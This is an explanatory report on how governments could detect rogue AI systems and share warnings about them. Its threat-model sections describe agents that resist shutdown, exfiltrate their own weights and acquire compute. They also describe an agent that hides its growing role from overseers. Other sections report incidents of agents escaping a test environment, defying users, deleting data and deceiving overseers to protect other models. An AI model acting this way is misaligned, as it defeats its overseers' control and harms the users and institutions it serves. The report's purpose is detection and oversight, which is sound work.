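# Sharing information between governments on the detection of rogue AI systems

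## What a rogue AI system is and why governments would warn each other

A rogue AI system is one that acts in ways its developer and operator did not authorise and cannot readily stop or correct. Because such a system is software, it can run in one country while the company that built it is based in another, so a government that finds signs of it may hold information that other governments need. Proposals for sharing such information are recent. There is little public evidence that governments do so, and the United States and China agreed only in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents.

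*AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Techdirt, 2026) criticises the word "rogue" as an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits headlines but hinders understanding. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect such systems, acknowledges the risk of anthropomorphism but keeps the vocabulary for convenience, without making any claim about machine minds. Defining a rogue system by whether its actions were authorised and whether it can be stopped avoids most of this difficulty, because investigators can ask who permitted what and whether the shutdown worked without settling what the system "wanted".

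Loss of control is the broader situation in which nobody responsible for an AI system can reliably direct it or shut it down. Definitions differ. Bengio and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reserve the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) sets a lower threshold, applying the term when operators cannot reliably predict, constrain or override a system's objectives, and counts events of July 2026 at OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute as loss-of-control incidents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes people passively ceding control, which need not involve a rogue system. Two governments using different definitions could disagree on whether the same event called for a warning. The lower threshold seems more useful for warnings,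 since one that arrives when control cannot be recovered comes too late to help much.

### One set of signs, four explanations

Misuse, malfunction and state attack can all resemble a rogue system. In misuse, the system follows a person's instructions to do harm. A state attack may involve the same tools, but an intelligence service or a military unit gives the orders. An ordinary malfunction is a fault that the operator can correct once someone notices it. In December 2025, for example, a coding agent at Amazon Web Services that was assigned a routine bug deleted and rebuilt the live production environment, causing a 13-hour outage. Bollinger and colleagues treat the episode as a small-scale version of an agent exceeding its task. It counts as a malfunction rather than a rogue system because nothing in their account suggests that staff could not stop the agent.

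A hypothetical case shows how hard it can be, in the first hours, to tell whether a rogue AI system is behind an intrusion. A hospital group in Chile finds that an intruder has used a stolen password to open new administrator accounts. The accounts copy files to rented computers in Finland, work through the night without pausing, and send steady requests to an inference provider, a company that runs AI models on its own computers and sells access to them. The cause could be a criminal steering an AI agent (a model that carries out many steps by itself) towards patient data, a contractor's maintenance agent that misread an instruction to back up the system, a foreign intelligence service, or an agent that escaped a developer's test environment and is gathering computers to run on. The hospital's logs could look the same in every case, and its records may not show any of what investigators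 need to tell these cases apart: whether a person gave the instructions, whom that person works for, and whether the operator can halt the agent by withdrawing its access.

How an incident is classified determines which channel governments use to report it. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) propose a channel for malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and misuse by non-state actors. They would leave clearly adversarial incidents attributed to a state to other mechanisms. But governments often learn late which model, operator or state was behind an incident, so Elmgren and Koh would limit the channel to technical facts and keep attribution out of it. This seems right, because the Chilean government could describe the accounts and the traffic long before it could name a culprit.

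### The agent that leaves and the agent that stays

Bollinger and colleagues developed two threat models, which are structured accounts of how control could fail and what traces the failure would leave. In one, called the Power-Seeking Agent, an AI agent gets beyond its developer's control because it copies itself out, someone steals the model, or it schemes. The agent then accumulates computing power, money, labour or energy in ways that lead to significant harm.

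Their scenario begins inside a leading laboratory. After a routine update to its reward function (the score that training teaches a model to raise), an agent starts to optimise for its own preservation. An approaching evaluation may lead to its modification or shutdown. Over several weeks, the agent files plausible requests for more computing power. It also uses compromised credentials to copy its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to outside cloud computers. By the time researchers notice the unusual use of computing power and try to isolate the system, several copies are running elsewhere. Money from automated bug-bounty submissions, held in cryptocurrency, pays for more computers.

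A rogue AI agent has no associates or ideology to trace, but investigators can trace the laboratory that built it, the training that shaped it, and the deployment that gave it room to act. This becomes harder as the agent acquires infrastructure of its own. The agent might not even need to move its weights. Bollinger and colleagues note that it could keep running by buying access from commercial inference providers under a pseudonym, in which case monitoring for stolen weights would not detect it.

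In the other threat model, Institutional Compromise, an institution gives an agent lawful access to powerful systems, such as military logistics, hospital resources or an energy grid, and the agent exploits or mishandles that access without having to escape. In the example scenario, a defence ministry rushes a supply-chain agent into service. The agent pursues its efficiency targets, reroutes supplies based on its own threat assessments, and gives its overseers justifications that satisfy them but obscure how much it now decides. After six months, the ministry can hardly override it without disrupting operations. Supply shortages at forward positions become apparent only once fighting has begun. Everyone knows which system is responsible, but it is hard to recognise that its behaviour has moved from optimisation to compromise.

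The authors judge that Institutional Compromise requires no new capability, since the institution hands over the access that a power-seeking agent would have to win. They consider it the nearer-term priority for detection. Yet it fits poorly with a system of urgent warnings. Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event that endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response, and they explicitly exclude slow-onset problems such as model drift. A ministry whose logistics have drifted for half a year may never have such an event to report, and it would have military reasons to keep quiet. The two threat models can also overlap. If the supply-chain agent began to acquire computers or money outside the ministry, it would leave external traces, and other governments would have a more direct stake in the case.

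These threat models are tools for thinking, not empirical findings. The team had twelve weeks and 14 expert interviews, and called its frameworks exploratory. It wrote in June 2026 that no real-world loss-of-control incident had been confirmed, but that was soon out of date. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face, as Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*.

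### Why one government may not see enough

Suppose the intruder in Chile is an escaped agent, a Canadian company developed the model, and more copies are running on computers in Malaysia. Canada can question the developer, read its logs and learn how to recognise a copy. Finland can obtain the rental records for the computers that received the files. Chile knows what damage was done and how the agent got in. Malaysia may know nothing. If Finland shuts down its machines, the Malaysian copies keep running. If Canada doesn't share what it has learned from the developer, the other three countries have to work out for themselves how to recognise a copy.

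The economics of AI make this spread plausible. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, while a single cluster of only a few can run the finished model. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. No one has yet found a way to prove that every copy is gone, so even a government that acts promptly and honestly cannot assure its neighbours that none remain.

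Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes containing such a system, which means cutting it off from the computers, networks and power it depends on, from the later work of eliminating it. A contained system might leave dormant copies on scattered devices and start again when the restrictions ease, so countries would need to agree on when to lift restrictions as well as when to impose them. If a system is entrenched abroad, Gruetzemacher sees a choice between coordinating with the other state and violating its sovereignty. Elmgren and Koh fear that without a communication channel, one government may misread an AI incident as a hostile act and escalate.

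One fair objection to sharing is that the US government might see nearly everything without foreign help when a closed model runs only on its developer's servers. Barnett acknowledges that most AI chips are in American data centres, and Bollinger and colleagues find that frontier reasoning runs through a small number of cloud providers. The case for sharing is stronger for models whose weights have leaked or can be downloaded by anyone. It also grows as chips spread, and Barnett reports that their number in smaller countries is rising fast.

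### Reports, notices, routine exchange and response

Writers on AI incidents often use "information sharing" to cover several different activities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, distinguishes three in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It describes sharing as a continuous exchange that runs in several directions and depends on trust. Reporting follows a particular event and usually runs one way, from a company to an authority, under a legal duty. Response is the real-time work of containing an incident and recovering from it.

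Elmgren and Koh applied these distinctions to relations between states. They write "notification" instead of "reporting" because "reporting" suggests regulation, and the channel they propose would be voluntary. The two are easy to confuse in practice, since a company's report to its own government and that government's notice to another may cover the same event and be sent only hours apart.

| Activity | Who takes part | When | Purpose |
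|---|---|---|---|
| Report | A company or member of the public, to its own government | After an event that meets a stated threshold | Awareness and oversight |
| Notice | One government, to another | After the sender has assessed a particular incident or near miss | To let the receiver check and protect itself |
| Routine exchange | Governments, in both directions | Regularly, with no triggering event | Learning and prevention |
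| Incident response | The developer's teams, affected parties and, in serious cases, public agencies | In real time, once someone has identified the incident | Containment and repair |

In this vocabulary, an incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or escaped its limits. A near miss could have become a harmful incident, but someone stopped it or it ended by luck. The Forum holds that near misses generally belong in voluntary sharing, because a broad duty to report them would overwhelm officials with weak signals and discourage companies from volunteering early warnings. This is a reasonable argument, though it comes from the companies that would have to do the reporting. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a later IAPS proposal by Godek and Elmgren, also lists routine information sharing separately from notification procedures, alongside shared definitions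 and a review after each incident.

In the invented case, the hospital's security staff see the odd traffic, which is an indicator, an observable trace that points to a rogue system without proving it. They report it to the Chilean authorities, who make a national assessment by comparing the traffic with other cases and asking whether a criminal or a faulty backup would explain it equally well. If a rogue system remains a serious possibility, Chile sends a notice to Finland, where computers received the files, and perhaps to Canada. Finnish officials check the notice against the hosting company's records before they act, because it could be a false alarm, an alert about a system that is not rogue. Any of these steps can fail, and Elmgren and Koh admit that domestic incident reporting remains underdeveloped in both the United States and China. Even if every step works, the notice does not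 stop a rogue system by itself, and the Forum warns that a duty to report does not create the capacity to respond.

### How likely serious cases are, and what follows for sharing

Experts disagree widely about the danger. According to Bengio and colleagues, a severe loss of control would require capable systems, a tendency to use those capabilities against human control, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. Some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. Others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026, before that summer's incidents, that existing systems could not sustain the long autonomous operation such a scenario needs.

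The experimental evidence does not settle the matter. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight relevant properties on whether each test measured what it was meant to measure, covered the whole property, and would hold outside the laboratory. They concluded that loss of control is "weakly plausible", a rating of the quality of the evidence, not of the probability. Strategic deception had the broadest support, while the two available studies of autonomous replication had conflicting results. The review covers systems only up to mid-2025, and the researchers caution that it may be impossible to run a realistic test of the most dangerous properties responsibly.

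People who agree about the size of the risk can still disagree about whether governments should share information. Barnett, who is very worried, wants states to exchange information about their data centres and AI capabilities, partly so that each can see when a rival is close to developing dangerous AI. Someone equally worried could oppose a warning channel because a government might treat it as a substitute for preventing the training of dangerous models, which Barnett argues is far easier than containing them afterwards. A sceptic could support the channel because it would also help with stolen models, criminal misuse and malfunctions, none of which depends on a machine escaping human control. Elmgren and Koh also rank it among the cheapest instruments available. Another sceptic might object that staff would spend time on false alarms, and Uuk and colleagues themselves caution regulators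 against diverting resources from risks with firmer evidence.

Elmgren and Koh identify a political objection on the American side, that China may demand concessions in return for taking part. The best safeguard they offer is for both governments to feel about equally threatened, because a government that expects to benefit from the warnings has less reason to bargain over them.

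## Finding signs of a rogue system, and who can see them

Before one government can warn another about a rogue AI system, someone has to notice it, often a company or a private user. The evidence is in developers' logs, network records, invoices, victims' files and posts on social media. In the invented case from Chile, the hospital, the hosting company in Finland and the inference provider would each hold part of the evidence, possibly under a different country's law.

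### Twelve traces, rated

In a June 2026 study, Bollinger and colleagues set out which signs of a rogue AI system an outsider could look for. They relied mainly on open-source intelligence, the collection and analysis of publicly available information, and borrowed techniques that security analysts use to study hackers. Their 14 interviewees came from fields such as AI security, non-proliferation intelligence, human rights investigation and AI safety research. They identified 12 observable traces and rated each for feasibility and detection value. Feasibility is how reliably an analyst could detect the trace with current open-source methods, given that a capable agent might mask it. Detection value is how much an analyst would learn from finding it.

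| Trace | Feasibility | Detection value |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts, shared by users, of AI systems that defy instructions or manipulate people | High | High |
| Work far more thorough than the task requires, or great skill spent on a trivial goal | High | High |
| Network traffic to inference providers | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that obscure how much a system is doing | Medium | High |
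| Unexpected outside connections, or copies on other computers | Low (high with regulatory access) | High |
| Procurement, budget and regulatory records that show an institution drifting | High | Medium |
| Public code repositories, including leaked keys and traces of unapproved AI tools | High | Medium |
| Entries in AI incident databases | High | Medium |
| Vendors' security records and lists of software components | Medium | Medium |
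| Habits in how agents set up infrastructure, such as preferred domain names | Medium | Medium |
| Odd chains of decisions, such as carrying out an entire attack without outside help | Medium | Medium |
| Continuous activity at a pace no human keeps | Medium | Low |

The study gives priority to collecting transcripts that users share, linking infrastructure records to spot unexpected connections or copies, and comparing what a system tells its operators with what it does. It treats traffic to inference providers as the most important part of the infrastructure work. A later chapter gives a slightly different list: transcripts, over-thorough or disproportionate output, and inference traffic.

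They also maintain that analysts can pursue their priorities without help from AI developers or intelligence services, but they rate unexpected connections and copies as hard to find without regulatory access. A government is better placed than an independent analyst to find these, at least where the relevant company operates on its territory.

### What the developer can see

While a system runs on its developer's computers, the developer has the most evidence of what it is doing. Its logs can record the agent's inputs and outputs, the tools it called and the computing power it used. According to Bollinger and colleagues, the most significant signs that an agent is trying to leave are unusual allocations of computing power, odd internal calls between programs, and attempts to copy the model weights. The developer controls access to all of this evidence. One machine learning engineer they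 interviewed suggested a subtler sign, an agent that runs code continuously but saves less and less of its work.

Some evidence suggests that such records survive an agent's misconduct. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent knowingly exceeded its task and did something to conceal this. In five, its steps could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent took effective steps to disable a monitor or erase evidence from its logs. But the catalogue can include only incidents that someone noticed, so it is weak evidence of how often logs fail.

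Developers' monitoring also has gaps, such as those METR reported at OpenAI in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026). Models' visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they do, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

Government testers can also have blind spots. Scientific American reported on an evaluation in which the same institute had deliberately given agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safety filters. Some agents went beyond their instructions, even when they could have completed the task as intended. The institute had no purpose-built system for monitoring the evaluation in real time.

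Developers can generally monitor only what runs on their own computers. They cannot watch a stolen copy running elsewhere or an open model that someone has downloaded, and some providers let business customers switch off the logging of inputs and outputs. Developers also have a commercial interest in how people perceive their systems. An open-source investigator told Bollinger and colleagues that dramatic stories about AI, including stories of systems "going rogue", may serve marketing or investor relations. The investigator's example was a social network supposedly populated by AI agents, where later analysis suggested that people ran or directed many of the accounts. Governments would therefore do well to ask for the logs underlying a developer's account.

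### Why traffic to inference providers matters

The case for watching inference traffic rests partly on the hardware that frontier models need. A cybersecurity director told Bollinger and colleagues that a frontier-capable system needs at least eight to sixteen GPUs, the specialised chips that run AI models, and that some designs need 72 or more. A software engineer described the reasoning of models on consumer machines costing under $5,000 as extremely limited. An agent that depends on frontier-level reasoning but lacks suitable hardware must therefore send its questions to a company that has it, and only a few cloud providers run frontier models.

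Every reasoning step then produces an outbound request to a known address. The agent's machine will usually also look up that address in the domain name system, the internet's directory. Both actions can leave records on the network, even if the agent's other behaviour looks ordinary. An agent can easily imitate working hours and writing style, but it cannot do without computation. This is why the paper calls the traffic a structural detection point, and why the director called monitoring it "the single most reliable detection strategy available today".

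Developers increasingly improve results by letting a model compute for longer on each question, not only by training larger models. The study cites industry projections that running models would account for about two-thirds of AI computing by 2026, up from one-third in 2023. The more an agent's ability depends on this computation, the more of its activity is likely to pass through companies that sell computing power.

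Members of the public can see very little of the traffic to an inference provider, although the phrase "open-source intelligence" suggests otherwise. The provider knows the account, the volume of requests and, unless logging is off, their content. A network operator or hosting company can see when a machine contacts the provider, but encryption normally hides what it sends. The machine's owner can also see the connections if it keeps records. The authors acknowledge that most of the relevant data is private and suggest testing whether the records that British internet providers must already keep for a year could support anonymised analysis.

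Telling a rogue agent from an ordinary customer is harder. Software developers send these providers so many requests that only unusual scale or timing stands out. Context helps, such as which machine is sending the requests. A steady stream from a programmer's laptop is unremarkable, but the same stream from a hospital's file server would need explaining, because the server has no obvious reason to contact an inference provider.

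The hardware argument is also limited because eight to sixteen GPUs fit in one or two servers. Someone who holds a capable model's weights can rent a few servers and never contact an inference provider. The company that rents out the servers may then be the only outside observer, and it would see heavy use of its chips without necessarily knowing which model was running. The concentration of inference is therefore most useful for detecting agents that use closed models through commercial access.

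Billing records can connect an account to a payer, but a rogue system's charges may be too small to attract attention. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a highly active agent could produce more than five million output tokens (the fragments of text in which models write) a day, at a cost of about $75. That is roughly $2,250 a month, which would hardly stand out among a provider's business customers. A thousand copies would cost $75,000 a day and be much harder to overlook, unless the charges were spread across many unrelated accounts. One of the study's interviewees thought it "deeply unlikely" that companies would share safety data voluntarily, so governments may get access only if the law requires companies to hand over records.

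### From cloud hosting to local machines

How much anyone can see depends on where an agent reasons and where it acts. Bollinger and colleagues compare four arrangements.

When a company runs an agent entirely in the cloud for its own use, the model provider logs the calls for each reasoning step, and the company's monitoring software records what the agent did, sometimes including the exact tools it used. Outsiders see almost nothing unless someone leaves a dashboard or log file exposed, but a government that knows whom to ask may be able to obtain the records.

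A software vendor may instead build an agent into a product that hundreds of organisations use. The vendor can see patterns across all its clients, while each client gets a filtered view of its own activity. If the same fault appeared in Brazil, Kenya and Poland, the vendor might be the only one able to tell that the cases were connected.

In a hybrid arrangement, the agent opens files and runs commands on a local machine but does its reasoning in the cloud. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code works this way. Records of the agent's actions stay with the machine's owner, while its requests to the inference provider cross the network. This arrangement favours outside observers most, because the agent's normal operation produces this network traffic even if nobody makes a mistake.

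A fully local agent runs an open model on its operator's own hardware. No provider logs its requests or bills for them, so it leaves almost no external traces. The people and businesses that deal with it may be the only ones to notice anything, and their complaints could be the only visible record.

Detection weakens as AI moves towards local operation, mainly because each step removes a company that would have kept records. The study's interviewees expected cost to slow this shift. One engineer said that the price of computer memory had tripled between 2024 and early 2026, and expected this to keep advanced AI in the cloud. But the study also cites an analysis of 8,608 collections of open models with altered safety behaviour, which users had downloaded 43.1 million times. The altered models complied with 80 per cent of unsafe prompts, compared with 19.2 per cent for the originals. These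 figures show that many people already run models that no provider can monitor, but not that the models could sustain a rogue agent.

### Network and hosting records open to anyone

Some infrastructure records are public or available to any analyst. Passive DNS databases show which internet addresses a domain name has pointed to over time. Certificate transparency logs list the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, and hosting data shows which company runs a server. An investigator who links these records might find that an agent has set up new servers or spread across several cloud companies. The records do not show what software runs on a server, and a machine without a public name may not appear in them.

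Agents may also have recognisable habits. An engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that agents may favour certain domain names, default to particular cloud providers, or leave oddities such as misplaced emojis in system health checks. Bollinger and colleagues propose a shared repository of these patterns, but concede that one anecdote about emojis does not justify much investment. Another interviewee warned that agents increasingly write custom infrastructure for each deployment, which would leave no common pattern to collect.

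Public code repositories can also reveal the activity of AI agents. In one documented case, an agent was active for 56 hours without a break, longer than any person could have managed. Repositories may become less useful for this, because programmers increasingly keep AI-modified code private when they do not trust its quality enough to put their names to it. Satellite images and announcements of chip purchases can show where large data centres are being built. This helps a government work out where powerful systems could run, but not whether one has escaped.

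Open records are very useful in warnings between states because the receiver can check them. If Chile gives Finland a domain name and a date, Finnish analysts can look up the domain's history without seeing the hospital's files.

### What victims and host institutions can see

The hospital's logs would show how the intruder behaved. Bollinger and colleagues asked three specialists whether behaviour could distinguish an autonomous agent from a person using AI, and all three considered output the most reliable guide. Human attackers have limited time and energy, so they tend to do the minimum. An agent may do far more than its goal requires, or use methods as advanced as a state intelligence service's against a target with hardly any defences. Human criminals also often buy stolen passwords on underground markets, whereas an agent that carried out every step itself would leave no trail of purchases.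 The specialists had little faith in timing, so the fact that the intruder worked through the night without pausing would prove little in Chile.

The study expresses the reasoning behind such judgements as a conditional probability, *p*(*v* | *π*, *θ*), adapted from research on evaluating AI models. Here *v* is the behaviour that analysts want to flag, *π* is the context they can observe, and *θ* is the system's hidden properties, such as its actual objective. Backing up data during business hours is normal, but the same authorised action at three in the morning, to an outside server, is more suspicious because *π* has changed. In a laboratory, researchers can hold *θ* fixed, vary *π*, and measure how the probability of *v* changes. A defender can observe only the contexts that arise, and may not know which system is acting or whether a person is directing it. The formula shows what the probability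 depends on but doesn't supply any numbers. To conclude that a particular alert probably comes from a rogue agent, an analyst would also need to know how rare such agents are.

Victims may not collect the evidence that governments need. One cybersecurity practitioner said that security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks, do not record whether an attack involved AI, because knowing this does not help them stop it. A software engineer thought it futile to look for technical differences between agents and people, and advised treating agents like human intruders. That is sensible for a hospital that wants to remove an intruder quickly, but it does not help a government decide whether copies of the same agent might be running in other countries.

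When an institution has chosen to use an agent, all the agent's access is authorised, so analysts would instead look for contracts going to fewer suppliers, spending that departs from stated strategy, or changes that gradually widen the system's role. Many of the relevant records are public and go back decades, which gives analysts a baseline. The records can show that an institution has changed course, but not that an AI system caused the change. Only insiders can establish whether the system's recommendations still match what its commanders or managers intend, and they may have stopped checking. Several interviewees described people reviewing agents' work less critically as the agents proved useful.

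### The Loss of Control Observatory

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, built a prototype called the Loss of Control Observatory to collect evidence published by users. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), funded by the UK AI Security Institute, describes how the Observatory works and what it found. The Observatory looks for scheming, which the paper defines as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for related behaviour such as open disobedience.

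The researchers began with 3,391,950 posts on the social network X from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Each post mentioned AI alongside a term for scheming or a shocked reaction, and included either an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model, told to keep anything doubtful, discarded 94.6 per cent of them, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, then read the remaining posts and their screenshots and scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9, with instructions to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more, and merging duplicates reduced these to 698 separate incidents.

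Two experts rated 52 posts by hand to check the scoring. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Claude Opus 4.6's agreement with the experts' consensus was 0.77, and the experts' agreement with each other was 0.70. This is reassuring, but the sample is small, and some of the incidents under review involved Claude models.

The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold, so growing public discussion does not seem to explain the whole rise. But developers released several more capable agents during those months, and more people may have used them. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say they cannot separate a greater tendency to scheme from wider use or changes in reporting.

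Most of the 698 incidents were modest, and 516 received the minimum qualifying score of 5. One received an 8, and none received a 9. In the highest-scoring case, an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post shaming him. In other cases, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user told it to stop, and an agent created and deployed a second agent without asking for approval. The researchers found no catastrophic scheming. They also caution that poor understanding of instructions could explain some of the most damaging cases, including the deletion of 2.5 years of student data.

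Most of these reports come from people who were using the AI system at the time, which is their main limitation for a government worried about escaped systems. An agent that had escaped its operator's control would have no user to post a screenshot. The matplotlib case is closer to what a government would need, because the maintainer who documented the agent's conduct was its target, not its user. The Observatory is better suited to showing which kinds of misconduct are becoming common than to finding a particular rogue system.

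The sample has other weaknesses. Users of X are disproportionately technology professionals, and many companies forbid staff to share transcripts. People can also fake screenshots, though links to shared chats are harder to fake. The researchers don't know how many uneventful conversations took place, so they cannot calculate how often any model schemes. Bollinger and colleagues put this method among the top priorities in both their lists, but Shaffer Shane was the expert adviser on their project, so their endorsement is not fully independent.

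Incident databases provide a slower and broader record. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) counted 109 new entries in the AI Incident Database from February to April 2026, some of them about older events. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the database contained only a small fraction of the incidents they had collected, which they attribute to its reliance on news stories. They note that databases can take days or months to add a report, while automated collection from social media could produce a first signal within minutes. Someone would still have to contact the user or the developer to check it.

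### Money and intercepted signals

An agent has to pay for computing power unless it uses someone else's. Payment companies and banks may see unusual purchases, and many cryptocurrency transactions appear on public ledgers that any government can read. A ledger shows that money moved between accounts, but not whether a person or an AI agent controlled them. One specialist warned Bollinger and colleagues that analysts tend to overestimate what such records reveal about a specific agent. Bollinger and colleagues found little research on agents' finances and list the subject as a priority for further work.

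Signals intelligence, which agencies gather by intercepting communications, could fill some gaps. An agency might see contacts between a compromised machine and an inference provider, or messages between agents in different countries. The study describes its strongest lead on escaped agents as close to this field. Agencies would still have to deal with encryption and distinguish a rogue agent from ordinary software, and they might be reluctant to disclose how they had learned of a system.

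A convincing case would probably combine several kinds of evidence. In the Chilean example, payment records might link the Finnish computers to the inference account, and network records might show that both were in contact with the hospital at the same hour. The authors found no institution that combines these disciplines to look for rogue AI, and they propose an international monitoring body to do so.

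### Insiders, and agents that report agents

Employees may know about a problem that a company has not disclosed, or that managers ignored an alert. Bollinger and colleagues list possible signs of trouble at a laboratory, including researchers leaving or publicly stating concerns, and sudden changes in hiring or in cooperation with outside evaluators. These are weak indicators by themselves, since people leave jobs for many reasons. A whistleblower who can identify a specific log, test or internal message is far more useful, because investigators then know what to ask for. But staff can report only what they have seen, and they may be bound by confidentiality agreements or misunderstand events outside their own team.

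In September 2026, Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) reported on two new hotlines that let AI agents report suspected misbehaviour by other agents. The idea has some appeal because agents that work together may exchange far more messages than any person could read. It also addresses a gap that Bollinger and colleagues noted in June, that existing incident systems took reports only from people.

Such reports may be unreliable. Bollinger and colleagues cite research in which AI models acted to protect other models from deletion and deceived their overseers, and a model with that tendency would be a poor source of reports. A person could also instruct an agent to file a false report, or an agent could mistake an authorised security test for an attack. A hotline report is best treated as a reason to examine the logs. Bollinger and colleagues also found no mechanism that committed governments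 or companies to investigate the incident reports they received, and a hotline for agents would need one as much as a hotline for people does.

### Methods without a confirmed test case

Bollinger and colleagues did not validate their methods on a confirmed rogue system. Researchers can study the July break-in at Hugging Face, but a single case cannot show how often a method would miss a rogue system or flag a harmless one. The ratings in Bollinger and colleagues' table are expert judgements, some based on only three or four interviews.

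The interviewees also disagreed about how to search for a new threat. An AI safety researcher favoured anomaly detection, in which software learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it. A security engineer who had worked on such systems said "we never really succeeded at that", and reported better results from signatures, which are descriptions of known threats compiled by hand. Someone has to have seen a threat before a signature can be written for it. It would therefore be very useful for the first government to confirm a rogue system to give others a description precise enough for them to search their own records.

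Until then, the authors recommend exercises in which autonomous agents operate in controlled environments while defenders try to detect them. They also want security teams to start recording signs of AI involvement in ordinary attacks. Both measures would help governments learn which indicators deserve a warning without waiting for a serious incident.

Whether a second government can confirm an indicator depends largely on where the record is. The government can look up a public record itself, but for a private log it needs cooperation from the sender or the company, or legal authority over a company that holds a copy.

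| Indicator | Who holds the evidence | Reliability | Could another government confirm it independently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual computing use or attempts to copy weights | Developer | Strong if logs are complete; blind to copies running elsewhere | Rarely, unless the developer operates under its law |
| Traffic to inference providers | Inference provider, network operator, owner of the machine; sometimes intelligence agencies | High value, but hard to separate from ordinary use | Partly, if the traffic crosses its networks or the provider is within its reach |
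| Billing and payment records | Cloud or inference provider, bank | Useful for linking accounts; a single agent may spend little | Only if it can obtain records from a company involved |
| Cryptocurrency transfers | Public ledgers, exchanges | Weak evidence that an AI agent was in control | Yes for the transfer, usually not for who or what made it |
| Domain, certificate and hosting records | Open to analysts | Good for linking servers; silent on what runs on them | Yes |
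| Over-thorough work or disproportionate skill | Victim | Experts' preferred behavioural sign, but untested | Only with the victim's logs or a similar attack at home |
| Institutional drift | The institution; partly in public records | Moderate; other causes are common | Partly, from published budgets and contracts |
| Transcripts shared by users | Users and social media platforms | Good for trends, weaker for a single event | Yes for the post; a shared chat link is better than a screenshot |
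| Incident database entries | Public databases | Moderate and often slow | Yes for the entry, not always for the event |
| Whistleblower's account | Current or former staff | Varies; stronger with documents | Rarely, without access to the person or the documents |
| Report from an AI agent | Hotline operator | Unproven | Only by checking the logs of the agents involved |

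## How the evidence reaches a government

A government can warn others only about what it knows, which depends partly on what companies must report to it. In July 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counted only two jurisdictions, China and the European Union, that had adopted mandatory reporting rules for incidents involving general-purpose AI. California followed that September. Legislators wrote these rules mainly for domestic oversight. The rules differ on whether an AI system's escape must be reported if no one has been hurt, and on whether the authority receiving a report may share it with a foreign government.

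### The European Union's two duties

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. One, in Article 73, covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that help run an electricity grid or screen job applicants. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must report serious incidents to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks products on sale. An incident is serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

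The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link or finds one reasonably likely, and normally within 15 days, according to Kennedys' *Comparative overview of reporting requirements under EU data protection and cybersecurity laws*. The limit is ten days for a death and, as the training company AI CERTs notes, two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The first report may be incomplete. Before informing the authorities, the provider must not investigate in a way that alters the system and could obscure the cause. This rule could preserve evidence that a second government would later want.

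Article 73 has little practical effect so far. The EU amended the Act with the Digital Omnibus on AI, published on 24 July 2026. Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* reports that the law postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the delay does not name Article 73, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but does postpone the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. A regulator would probably struggle to enforce a reporting duty for a category that does not yet apply. The European Commission had also not published its final guidance on the article by mid-2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

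Article 55 matters more for rogue systems because it covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk". Their providers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. According to National Law Review, the Omnibus did not change the timetable for this duty. The duty took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

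The Act requires only that these reports arrive "without undue delay". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which companies may sign as one way of showing that they comply, sets deadlines in days. Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks".

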